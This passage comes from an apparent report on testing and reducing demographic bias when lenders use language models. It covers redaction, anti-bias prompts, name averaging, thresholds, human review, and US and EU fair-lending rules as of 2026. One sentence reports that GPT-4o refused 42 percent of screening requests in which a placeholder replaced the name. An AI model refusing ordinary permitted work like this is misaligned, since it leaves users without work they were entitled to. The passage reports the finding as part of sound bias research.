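- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The bank limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
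- Only authorised people have access, and the bank documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Under the first condition, a bank should start with paired tests, which can use invented names and files. It can then argue that it needs data about real applicants because these tests cannot detect a neutral rule that disadvantages one group. The ban on access by others makes it risky to send applicants' ethnic origin to a developer's closed model for analysis, and it also rules out giving the data to a trusted third party under this exception. An outside organisation that collects the data itself would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

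The duty to delete the data conflicts with the need to defend old decisions. The bank can keep the totals for each group, its calculations and the reasons for its choices, but it may not be able to repeat the analysis later, so it should have someone check the analysis before it deletes the individual records.

Privacy authorities had reservations about the wider exception. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply but insisted that this must not weaken the protection of personal data, according to Mondaq. National Law Review reports that they wanted sensitive data to still be used only when strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test but has a broad scope, covering deployers of any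 AI system if the possible bias is serious enough.

Privacy is a reasonable concern, because a bank that records ethnic origin to prevent discrimination also creates a file that someone could steal or use to discriminate. Chhun and colleagues note that France has traditionally resisted collecting such data, but argue that nobody can detect a bias they cannot observe. The extended exception in the Omnibus does not oblige banks to look for bias, so a bank that prefers not to know can cite privacy as its reason for not checking.

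## Reducing bias without retraining the model

A bank that finds a gap cannot retrain a closed model, but it can change the text it sends, the accompanying instructions, how it uses the answers, and how much of the decision it leaves to the model. With an open-weight model, it can also correct the activations, as described earlier. Chhun and colleagues suggest combining several methods but warn that a strong correction for one characteristic can worsen bias on another. A bank that narrows a gap between men and women should therefore check that it has not widened one between younger and older applicants.

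### Removing names and other clues

The obvious first step is to delete names and addresses before the model reads a file. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested this with Japanese names. With the names included, the models scored female candidates 0.139 points higher than male ones, and removing the names eliminated 0.135 points of that difference. This result was almost guaranteed because the paired applications differed only in the name, whereas real letters contain other clues to gender. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42 percent of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

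Redaction software also misses some personal details. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a CV-sorting tool already in use by checking what it removed from 300 test CVs. The tool removed every email address, but only 87.9 percent of phone numbers and 96.6 percent of surnames. If a lender's software missed surnames at the same rate, it would leave about 340 in place among 10,000 applicants. Before the auditors fixed a fault, a middle initial could stop the tool from detecting any part of a name, as happened with "Ada K. Lovelace". Redaction software may also do worse on names that were rare in its own training data, so the lender should measure the share it misses for each group.

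Even perfect redaction leaves details in a résumé that can act as proxies for ethnicity or sex. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (*Small Changes, Big Impact*, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 anonymous résumés, using details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to suggest four ethnic groups in Singapore and two sexes. They found that languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave clues to sex. These details could change who got shortlisted. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured anonymous candidates from alumni groups at two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

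The bank could delete these details too, but some of them help the applicant. If the software removes "maternity leave" because it reveals the applicant's sex, the application shows an unexplained gap in employment. Other details matter to the lender. A mortgage lender needs the address to value the house, for example, though a separate program can do the valuation and pass only the figure to the language model. To measure how deleting details affects accuracy, the bank can run past loans through the system with and without them and compare how well each version predicts repayment.

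A paired test on names cannot check redaction, since the two versions are identical once the names are removed. The bank has to vary the clues that remain, such as schools, languages and grammar, and compare outcomes among its real applicants. It should also have the model assess each file separately. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine open-weight models choose between two résumés in 41,717 comparisons. The format of the question and the order of the options produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which could be mistaken for severe bias.

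### Fixed input formats

A fixed format removes clues in the way people write. Instead of the baker's letter, the model receives a form with fields such as years in business, monthly takings and the purpose of the loan. The fields and their order are the same for everyone. Clumsy English then has no effect, at least if the baker's answers are numbers or choices from a list.

The bank can ask applicants to fill in the form or have a language model rewrite their letters. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) describes a rewriting method that rephrases a prompt several times, removes clues to demographic group and style, and selects the answer the versions agree on. But rewriting can introduce its own bias, for instance if the model describes the same slow winter as "seasonal business" for one applicant and "unstable income" for another. The bank should run pairs through the rewriting step alone and then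 through the whole process, because a new layout can itself change the gap.

A form also leaves out anything its designers did not think to ask about. This is hardest on people with unusual finances, such as recent immigrants whose credit history is in another country. The bank can reduce the problem by adding a box where applicants can describe special circumstances, and having only a person read it.

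### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt costs almost nothing, and the two main mortgage studies disagree about whether it works.

When Bowen and colleagues put the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question to GPT-4 Turbo, the 8.5-point gap in approvals between Black and White applicants disappeared, at low credit scores as well as high ones. The gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points, or by about 60 percent. An instruction to comply with fair lending law did less, removing about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the interest rate gap.

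Agarwal and colleagues tried three longer instructions on their four small models. The first required fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. The second stated that the make-up of the neighbourhood must not influence the decision or the reasons. The third assigned the model the role of a fair lending examiner and warned that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table shows the gaps in approvals or denials, in percentage points.

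| Model | No instruction | Use no bias | Obey the law | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (Bowen and colleagues) | 8.5 | about 0 | about 2.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Agarwal and colleagues) | 12.0 | not tested | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B (same) | 8.8 | not tested | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (same) | 4.1 | not tested | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
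| Mistral-7B (same) | 0.6 | not tested | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut the gap by more than half in Llama-3.1-8B but slightly widened it in Qwen2.5-7B. Giving the model the role of an examiner widened the gap in three out of four models.

The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. With no instruction, the models cited "other" significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of 60 comparisons (15 for each model). This number rose to 35 with the legal instruction and 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 with the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood. Under the legal instruction, Qwen2.5-7B cited "other" in 68 percent of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois and 42 percent for matching White neighbourhoods, and gave fewer specific reasons for the Black neighbourhoods.

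The results for Llama-3.1-8B show why a bank has to check both decisions and reasons. The instruction that halved the model's gap in denials also changed the reasons it gave. It now cited credit history more often for the minority version in 10 of 15 combinations, up from none, even though the file contained no credit history. Bowen and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so nobody knows whether GPT-4 Turbo's reasons would have changed similarly.

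As a side effect, the instruction lowered the average interest rate for both groups, by 0.11 percentage points for White applicants and 0.32 for Black applicants, so the bank would earn less on both unless it raised its rates again. The suggested rates for White applicants also became slightly less sensitive to credit scores. A 61-point difference in score now changed the rate by 0.58 percentage points, down from 0.63. That loss is small, but a lender should check for it, since an instruction that evens out prices by ignoring risk would be a poor remedy.

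### Why the results conflict

The two studies most likely got different results because they signalled race differently. Bowen and colleagues gave the model a line stating the applicant's race, which is easy to connect with the instruction to "use no bias". Agarwal and colleagues gave the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which an instruction about race does not obviously cover. Their results fit this explanation, because in all four models an instruction naming the neighbourhood worked better than one citing the law. But this can't fully explain the difference, since even the instruction naming the neighbourhood hardly helped the finance model.

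Model size may matter too. GPT-4 Turbo is far larger than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models generally follow instructions better. The instructions also differed in position and format. Bowen and colleagues repeated their instruction directly before each question, while Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in a system message, a separate block of instructions at the start. The unfamiliar chat format mentioned earlier may have weakened the system message's effect.

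Separating these explanations would require testing the same instructions on the same models with stated race, names and neighbourhoods in turn. Bowen and colleagues tested their instruction only with stated race and only on GPT-4 Turbo. Their result is the most encouraging in the table, but their test is the least realistic, because a bank's files are much more likely to contain names than stated race.

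Anti-bias instructions can fail even in large commercial models. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, they failed once the prompt described a real employer. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the preference for Black candidates, but the preference returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10 percent of candidates. A lender could easily add a similar limit during a credit squeeze without considering its effect on fairness.

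Tan and colleagues found that asking a model for reasons may also amplify bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement encouraging diversity consistently reduced the difference between men and women, and that asking for reasons made models up to 40 percent less likely to hire a candidate at all.

### What an average gap can hide

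An instruction can narrow the average gap between groups while making individual decisions worse. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) took 65 yes-or-no cases, including loan applications, and wrote eight versions of each with different races and sexes. They also wrote a "blind" version of each case that mentioned neither, and measured how far the other answers were from the blind answer. They measured this distance in log-odds of a "yes", where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

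The average distance for GPT-4.1 was 3.85. Telling the model not to discriminate increased the distance to 4.85, even though the differences between groups partly shrank. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and sex increased it to 9.24. In one scholarship case, that request turned a preference for men into a larger preference for women. Some of the increase in distance came from a general shift towards "yes", which isn't unfair to any group but would still lead a lender to approve people it meant to refuse.

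Showing GPT-4.1 a redacted version and telling it to forget the original did not help (the distance was 7.25). Sending the redacted version to a fresh copy of the model helped, because that copy had never received the original. When the researchers passed the copy's answer back to the first model, it usually adopted that answer, and the significant preferences for particular groups disappeared.

A bank can send the redacted file in a new request and use the model's answer. If it needs the full file for another task, it must make a second query, which adds a short delay. Ordinary software should do the redacting where possible, since GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its own redactions when told to ignore race and sex.

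A bank should test whatever wording it chooses by running all its pairs with and without the instruction and comparing approvals, prices and reasons. It also needs to check accuracy on past loans and repeat the test after any change to the rest of the prompt.

### Averaging over names

A bank can also change how it uses the model's answers. Suppose a model scores the baker's application 0.62 under one name and 0.54 under another, and the bank approves applications that score at least 0.60. The outcome then depends on the baker's name. If the bank averages the two scores, the application gets 0.58 under either name, and the bank rejects it both times.

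For this to work, the bank has to use the same list of names for everyone. If $s(x,n_k)$ is the score for file $x$ under the name $n_k$, and the list contains $K$ names, the applicant's score is

$$\bar{s}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(x,n_k).$$

The applicant's own name does not appear in the formula, so it cannot affect the score. If the bank instead averaged the score under the applicant's real name with the score under one substitute, the real-name score would still have half the weight.

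In this example, averaging produced equality by leading the bank to refuse a loan it would otherwise have made to someone with the favoured name. How often this happens depends on the cut-off. Suppose the second name lowers every applicant's score by 0.08 compared with the first, and 90 percent of applicants have names like the first. Averaging lowers those applicants' scores by 0.04 and raises the others' by 0.04, so the average score falls by about 0.03. The bank can lower the cut-off for everyone by a similar amount to keep its overall approval rate steady.

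Unlike redaction, averaging keeps a normal name in every file, so the model is less likely to refuse the request. It also reduces random variation between runs. But using ten names takes ten queries, and the method doesn't address schools, dialect or any other clue that stays the same. For the retest, the bank should use names that are not on its list to confirm that the software replaces them everywhere in the file, then vary the remaining clues. It also has to recheck how well the score predicts repayment, because the average is a new score and the old cut-off may not suit it.

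Averaging works only for outputs that are numbers or can be converted to numbers, so summaries can't sensibly be averaged. If the model only approves or refuses, the bank can use the share of versions it approves as the score. Seven approvals under ten names would give a score of 0.7.

### Recalibration and separate thresholds

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to match how often borrowers repay. If 75 percent of the people who scored about 0.60 repaid, the bank replaces 0.60 with 0.75 and corrects the other scores the same way. Chhun and colleagues point out that this works with a black-box model as long as the bank can get its numerical scores, though it takes more work than moving a threshold.

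Recalibrating everyone's scores in the same way cannot change who ranks above whom, so if the bank approves the same number of people as before, it approves the same people and the gap between groups stays the same. Recalibration makes a score more meaningful and a cut-off easier to justify, but it reduces a disparity only if the bank treats groups separately.

Setting a different score threshold for each group can work very well mathematically. A bank could require 0.60 from group A and 0.55 from group B, and adjust the thresholds until approval rates or error rates match. Chhun and colleagues note that requiring equal error rates, a criterion called separation, generally leads to different thresholds when risk differs between groups.

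Setting a different threshold for each group creates a legal problem in the United States. Of two applicants who both score 0.57, the one from group B gets a loan and the one from group A does not, solely because of their group. If the groups are races or sexes, that is disparate treatment, even if the bank means well. Recalibrating scores separately for each group raises the same problem, because applicants with the same original score get different final scores.

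Using separate thresholds also has practical problems. The bank would need to know each applicant's group before deciding, and if it estimated the group from a surname and address, it would apply the wrong threshold to some people. Changing one group's threshold changes that group's approval rate and usually the number of defaults. Setting different thresholds for men and women could also widen a gap between age groups. A bank that uses separate thresholds where the law permits should therefore recheck its losses and the results for every other group whenever it adjusts a threshold.

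Using the same threshold for all applicants avoids the legal problem, and the bank may still consider fairness when choosing it. The bank could compare several thresholds, then have a person review applications close to the chosen one, where a small bias is most likely to change the result.

### Letting a scorecard make the decision

The bank can reduce the influence of any bias in the language model's judgement by using the model only to extract facts from the documents, such as the number of overdrafts in the past year. A conventional scorecard with published points then turns those facts into a decision. Anyone can check each fact against the bank statement, and the reasons for a refusal come from the scorecard.

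Some research supports giving the model a smaller role. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found bias when models had to make decisions but not when they summarised text. But *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that the length of résumé summaries varied slightly with the race and sex suggested by the candidate's name, even though almost none of the summaries mentioned the name. In the simulated hiring experiment described earlier, differences between summaries also affected who got an interview. Summarising involves many small choices about emphasis, unlike reporting a fact such as the number of overdrafts, which is either right or wrong.

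The question must be answerable from the document. "List all deposits over $5,000" is, but "Which deposits could be of foreign origin?" can lead the model to guess from names, as in the MortarBench test.

The model's errors can still affect some groups more than others. Suppose the scorecard gives 30 points for ten years in business, and the model overlooks this fact in 2 percent of letters from native speakers and 6 percent of letters from other applicants. The average loss is 0.6 points for the first group and 1.8 for the second, but each affected applicant loses all 30, which could easily decide the application. The bank can show applicants the extracted facts and let them correct mistakes before the decision.

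Using a scorecard reduces accuracy when it leaves out useful information. For example, an applicant may explain convincingly in a letter why last year's losses won't recur, but no field captures that. The bank can measure the drop in accuracy by comparing both systems on past loans. It should also check the model's error rate on each fact for each group, and then each group's approval rate, because a scorecard can have a disparate impact even if the model extracts every fact correctly.

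### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Disparities vary so much between models and prompts that a bank may be able to reduce one just by choosing a different model or prompt. The bank still applies the same rule to every applicant, so it avoids the problem of separate thresholds for different groups. It uses data on race or sex to compare systems but not to make decisions about individuals. The comparison also produces evidence that the bank may need in a disparate impact case.

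A search could go like this:

1. List the candidates before seeing any results. Four models, five prompts and two file layouts make 40 combinations.
2. Decide how much accuracy the bank is willing to give up, and which fairness measures it will use.
3. Run the same past loans and the same pairs through every candidate.
4. Discard candidates that are not accurate enough, then pick the one with the smallest disparity across all the groups tested.
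5. Test the winner again on files that played no part in the search.

The accuracy requirement rules out systems that treat groups equally only because they can't tell which applicants are likely to default. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the version of Gemma-3-12B without the later stages of training approved every mortgage application regardless of credit risk, so it would pass any comparison of approval rates. Small differences in accuracy are hard to detect, though. With 5,000 past loans, of which 500 defaulted, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of nearly 0.03. Testing every candidate system on the same loans makes the comparison more precise.

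The retest in the last step is essential because the best result in a large search is partly due to luck. Suppose all 40 candidates have a true gap of 3 points, and the bank measures each with 1,000 pairs, 11 percent of which disagree. The standard error is about 1 point. If the errors are independent, the smallest of the 40 measured gaps will be about 0.7 points on average, and the bank will seem to have removed three quarters of the gap when the true gap has not changed. On new files, the measured gap would probably return to about 3 points.

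Researchers disagree about whether making a system fairer has to make it less accurate. Chhun and colleagues describe one view that the two goals conflict whenever risk differs between groups, and another that better data and design can often improve both. A search will show whether the bank's current system could be more accurate, fairer or both, without a loss in either, though it won't settle the general question. The bank also has to read the reasons and summaries produced by the system it selects. In the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues, a search based on denials alone would have picked Mistral-7B, even though the reasons it gave for refusal were unequal.

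### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Banks often present human review as the final safeguard. The experiments give limited support for this.

In an experiment described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred certain races, and they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people who worked without the AI chose candidates from each group equally often, so the AI introduced the bias.

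Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. In an earlier account of the project, EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission research group, reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice. Ignoring the advice doesn't make review a better safeguard than following it, because a reviewer who ignores the model may avoid its bias and still apply their own.

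*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reported more encouraging results from an experiment using data from the online lender Prosper. People working with an AI consistently made fairer decisions than the AI alone. Telling them about the AI's bias helped them recognise and correct for it, but adding explanations of the AI's predictions to that warning did not make their decisions fairer. However, participants saw only a few simple facts about each loan, and a busy underwriter with a long file may be less careful.

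A bank should tell its reviewers what the tests found, for example that the model tends to underrate letters written in a second language. It can also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the model's recommendation. This takes more staff time, and reviewers who know about a bias may overcorrect, so the bank also has to check how their decisions affect other groups.

A bank can use its log of overruled decisions to check whether human review is helping. Suppose the model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and reviewers reverse 30 refusals in the first group and 12 in the second. The approval rates were equal before review and now differ by 1.8 percentage points. The reviewers may have had good reasons, so the bank should look at those 42 files and at how the loans perform.

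The bank can test the reviewers directly by giving them old files in which it has changed some of the model's recommendations. If they catch 60 percent of the wrong refusals for one group and 30 percent for another, the bank has found a problem that no test of the model could detect. It should repeat this test when it changes the model or how the screen presents recommendations, because either change could affect how much reviewers rely on them.

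## Producing evidence of fairness for credit decisions

A lender may eventually have to show its test results to someone outside the company. In the United States that could be a refused applicant, a bank examiner, a state attorney general or a court, and in the EU it could also be the authority that enforces the AI Act. The applicant needs a true and specific reason for the refusal. An examiner mostly checks whether the lender has the model under control. A court needs evidence of how the lender treated particular people or groups, and US law on that question changed in 2026.

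### Regulation B after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. For decades the regulation recognised disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed disparate impact from it, effective 21 July 2026. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and barred some lending programmes designed to help disadvantaged groups.

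The argument for dropping disparate impact rests mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Act has no phrase like the one in federal employment law that covers practices that "adversely affect" a person's status. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on wording in that law similar to the employment law's. Supporters of the change also argue that a lender afraid of being sued over every statistical gap may start managing its approvals by race, which is disparate treatment.

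Opponents point to what Congress intended. When Congress extended the Act to race in 1976, the Senate committee's report endorsed the effects test that courts used in employment cases. Regulation B cited this history for decades, and Congress amended the Act several times without removing the test.

Two organisations, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations, sued over all three changes on 29 October 2026 in the federal district court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them alongside the Legal Defense Fund. The organisations say that the old rule applied only to practices with no legitimate business justification, and that discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms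 in products that use AI. Rouzer also writes that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often regardless of credit score and income. That is true, but Bhutta and colleagues found only a small gap between similar applicants.

The argument from the wording is serious, but the practical case against the change is strong for language models. Disparate impact was the theory that covered neutral instructions to a model, such as the rule on employment gaps described earlier.

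A lender that stops measuring outcomes because of the amendment takes a risk. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could decide that the Act covers disparate impact regardless of Regulation B. The Act does protect a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. But that protection covers only what the lender did while the rule was in force, and a lender that collected no outcome data during that period would have none to show afterwards.

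### What US law still requires

Disparate treatment remains illegal, so paired tests have become more important relative to other evidence. When a decision changes with the applicant's name, the hard question is whether the lender intended to discriminate. In its 2025 proposal for the amendment, the CFPB kept liability for neutral criteria that a lender uses as a proxy, intending to disadvantage a group. A bank that rents a model without knowing how it responds to names has no such intention. If a test reveals the effect and the bank keeps using the model unchanged, it will be much harder for the bank to argue that it lacked intent, although knowing about an effect is not quite the same as intending it.

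The lender also has to explain refusals. Regulation B gives it 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet "internal standards" or reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. Neither the regulation nor the commentary exempts lenders that cannot explain their own model. A business with annual revenue of $1 million or less has much the same rights as a consumer, while a larger one has to ask for the reasons.

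The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interpreted the Act and no agency can overrule it. The Court required a claimant to identify the policy that causes the disparity, since a statistical gap alone is not enough. Besides mortgages, the Act covers loans to repair or improve a home, even if the home is not security for the loan. A lender that offers ordinary personal loans may therefore be covered when a customer borrows for a new roof.

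State law can go further. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used an automated underwriting model. According to the state, the model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. For several years Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. The state also alleged that some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and have written policies on its use of AI. No court ruled on the allegations, and the model was not generative, but the case is a good guide to the records an attorney general will ask for.

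Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that covered lending decisions and originally required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to a lender's duties there. *Artificial Intelligence Models in Financial Services* (2025), by lawyers at Orrick, describes state law in this area as a patchwork. A lender that operates in several states may find it simplest to collect the evidence that the strictest state requires.

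### The April 2026 guidance on models

Bank examiners look at a lender's controls as well as its compliance with these laws. From 2011 to April 2026, the main American guidance on controlling models was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies then replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

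The new guidance leaves out generative AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. A footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. A separate section applies the principles of model risk management to vendor products, even though vendors may withhold their code, data or methods. That section covers only models within the guidance's scope, so it doesn't apply to a rented language model.

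The guidance may still matter to a bank that uses a language model indirectly. If the language model turns a letter into a score that feeds a conventional scorecard, the scorecard is within scope, and the quality of its inputs affects its risk. If an underwriter reads the language model's summary instead, there may be no model within scope, though the applicant could be affected just as much.

Banks not covered by the guidance can still use its vendor section. That section describes sound practice as understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, then monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. A bank cannot inspect a closed language model's development data, but it can do most of the rest.

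The guidance is limited as a source of fairness evidence for three reasons. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so harm to applicants counts only indirectly, such as when it leads to a fine. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is also not enforceable, although examiners can still act on violations of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, in its version of the guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

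### The OCC's framework and the state playbook

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework to help its examiners assess AI in banks. Following a presidential order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term it applies even to ordinary uses of AI. The OCC lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may review, and says the framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, which are AI systems that can take actions themselves.

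The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple program with authority to make payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same logic, a model that summarises loan files deserves more scrutiny than one that answers questions about branch opening hours.

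Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the components. For a credit decision, a bank may consider how serious the consequences are, whether it can reverse them and how well it can explain the result. The table compares the two federal documents on the points that matter most to a lender using a third-party model.

| | Model guidance, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 |
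|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Excluded | The main subject |
| Vendors | Understand the product as far as possible, then monitor it | Treat vendor risk as part of assurance, and adapt validation to models that an outside company keeps updating |
| Testing | Normally before first use, with later checks against real outcomes | Range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on how important the use is |
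| Credit decisions | Conventional scoring models are within scope | Within scope, whatever the type of AI |
| Binding on banks | No | No |

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks still have good reason to read it, because it describes what an examiner may ask about. Alexander Boyd, a lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), advises banks to document what each AI tool may do, which customer data it can reach and who can shut it down, and to review their vendor contracts at the same time.

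Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the framework fails borrowers. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to work out how AI affects fair lending. This criticism is a little harsh, since Morrison Foerster's summary shows that the OCC recognises that AI can make an outcome harder to explain and that a bank's legal duties stay the same. But recognising the problem does not give examiners a method for finding it, and the summary mentions no instruction to compare reasons for rejection or approval rates between groups.

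The group also finds, with some justification, that the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners that banks do not need to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they are willing to accept) for AI, yet one of the components suggests that the board may set one.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks and that their umbrella group published the playbook in September 2026. It contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and a way of sorting AI uses by risk. States don't have to use it, but a state-chartered lender can organise its evidence around those questions and document requests to avoid a rush before an examination.

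Lenders cannot be sure how closely an examiner will look at fairness. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in routine examinations, including its use in lending and the risks from vendors. But the OCC (2025) dropped fixed examination requirements for community banks that went beyond the law, such as the fair lending risk assessment in every supervisory cycle. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the two agencies have told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. An examiner may therefore ask who can switch a model off without asking whether it treats Black and White applicants alike, and passing such an examination would show little about whether the lender discriminates.

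Under guidance that federal agencies proposed in September 2026, banks would remain liable for what outside suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

### Duties of lenders under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. This category includes a system that assesses a baker for a loan if she trades under her own name, but not one that assesses only her company. The duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027, after the postponement described earlier.

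A lender that uses AI to summarise bank statements for a credit assessment would be safer treating the system as high-risk than relying on the Act's exemption for some preparatory tasks. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate somebody's economic situation. A summary of an applicant's income, debts and spending comes very close to that.

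The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs, report serious problems to the provider and the authorities, and tell applicants that it uses the system. Applicants significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

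Before first using a credit-scoring system, the lender must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. It has to describe:

- how it will use the system
- how often and for how long
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

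The lender sends the results to the national authority, which for banks is normally their financial supervisor, and updates the assessment when something important changes. If the case is similar, it can reuse an earlier assessment or one the provider has made. The lender has to name the risks but not measure them, so it could complete the assessment without running a single paired test. The assessment therefore works best as a cover document with the test results attached.

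Lenders have good reason to prepare explanations of their credit decisions before December 2027, because other European law already applies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies on it heavily. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for human intervention and an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness.

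### An evidence file for a lender that summarises bank statements

A hypothetical lender with $6 billion in assets makes personal and small-business loans in several US states. It rents a closed language model from a developer. The model reads six months of an applicant's bank statements and writes a half-page summary under fixed headings such as income, regular payments and overdrafts. An underwriter reads the summary, decides whether to lend, and selects the reasons for any refusal. All the figures below are invented, but the lender would need these calculations.

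| Item in the file | What it can prove | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the lender allowed the model to do | Whether the model and the staff keep to it |
| Vendor documents | Which version the lender rented, and what it asked the developer | Whether the training left a bias |
| Paired tests | How much names change the summaries in this version | The effect of other clues, and of neutral rules |
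| Live outcomes | Roughly how results differ between groups | Why they differ |
| Accuracy of reasons | Whether the statements support the reasons | Whether those reasons decided the case |
| Alternatives | Which other systems the lender compared, and why it rejected them | Whether a better one exists |
| Approval and retests | Who accepted which risks, and when | Anything about a version nobody has tested |

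The first page of the file defines the model's purpose. The model may list facts from bank statements but may not recommend a decision, rate the applicant or guess at nationality, religion or health. Bank statements contain many clues to all three, such as a monthly transfer to a relative in Manila, a donation to a mosque or a payment to a clinic. The lender tells the model to write "regular donation" without naming the recipient. Staff check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no breach. With no failures in $n$ cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, or 1 percent here. If the lender handles 20,000 applications a year, up to 200 summaries could still break the rule, and the file should include that number.

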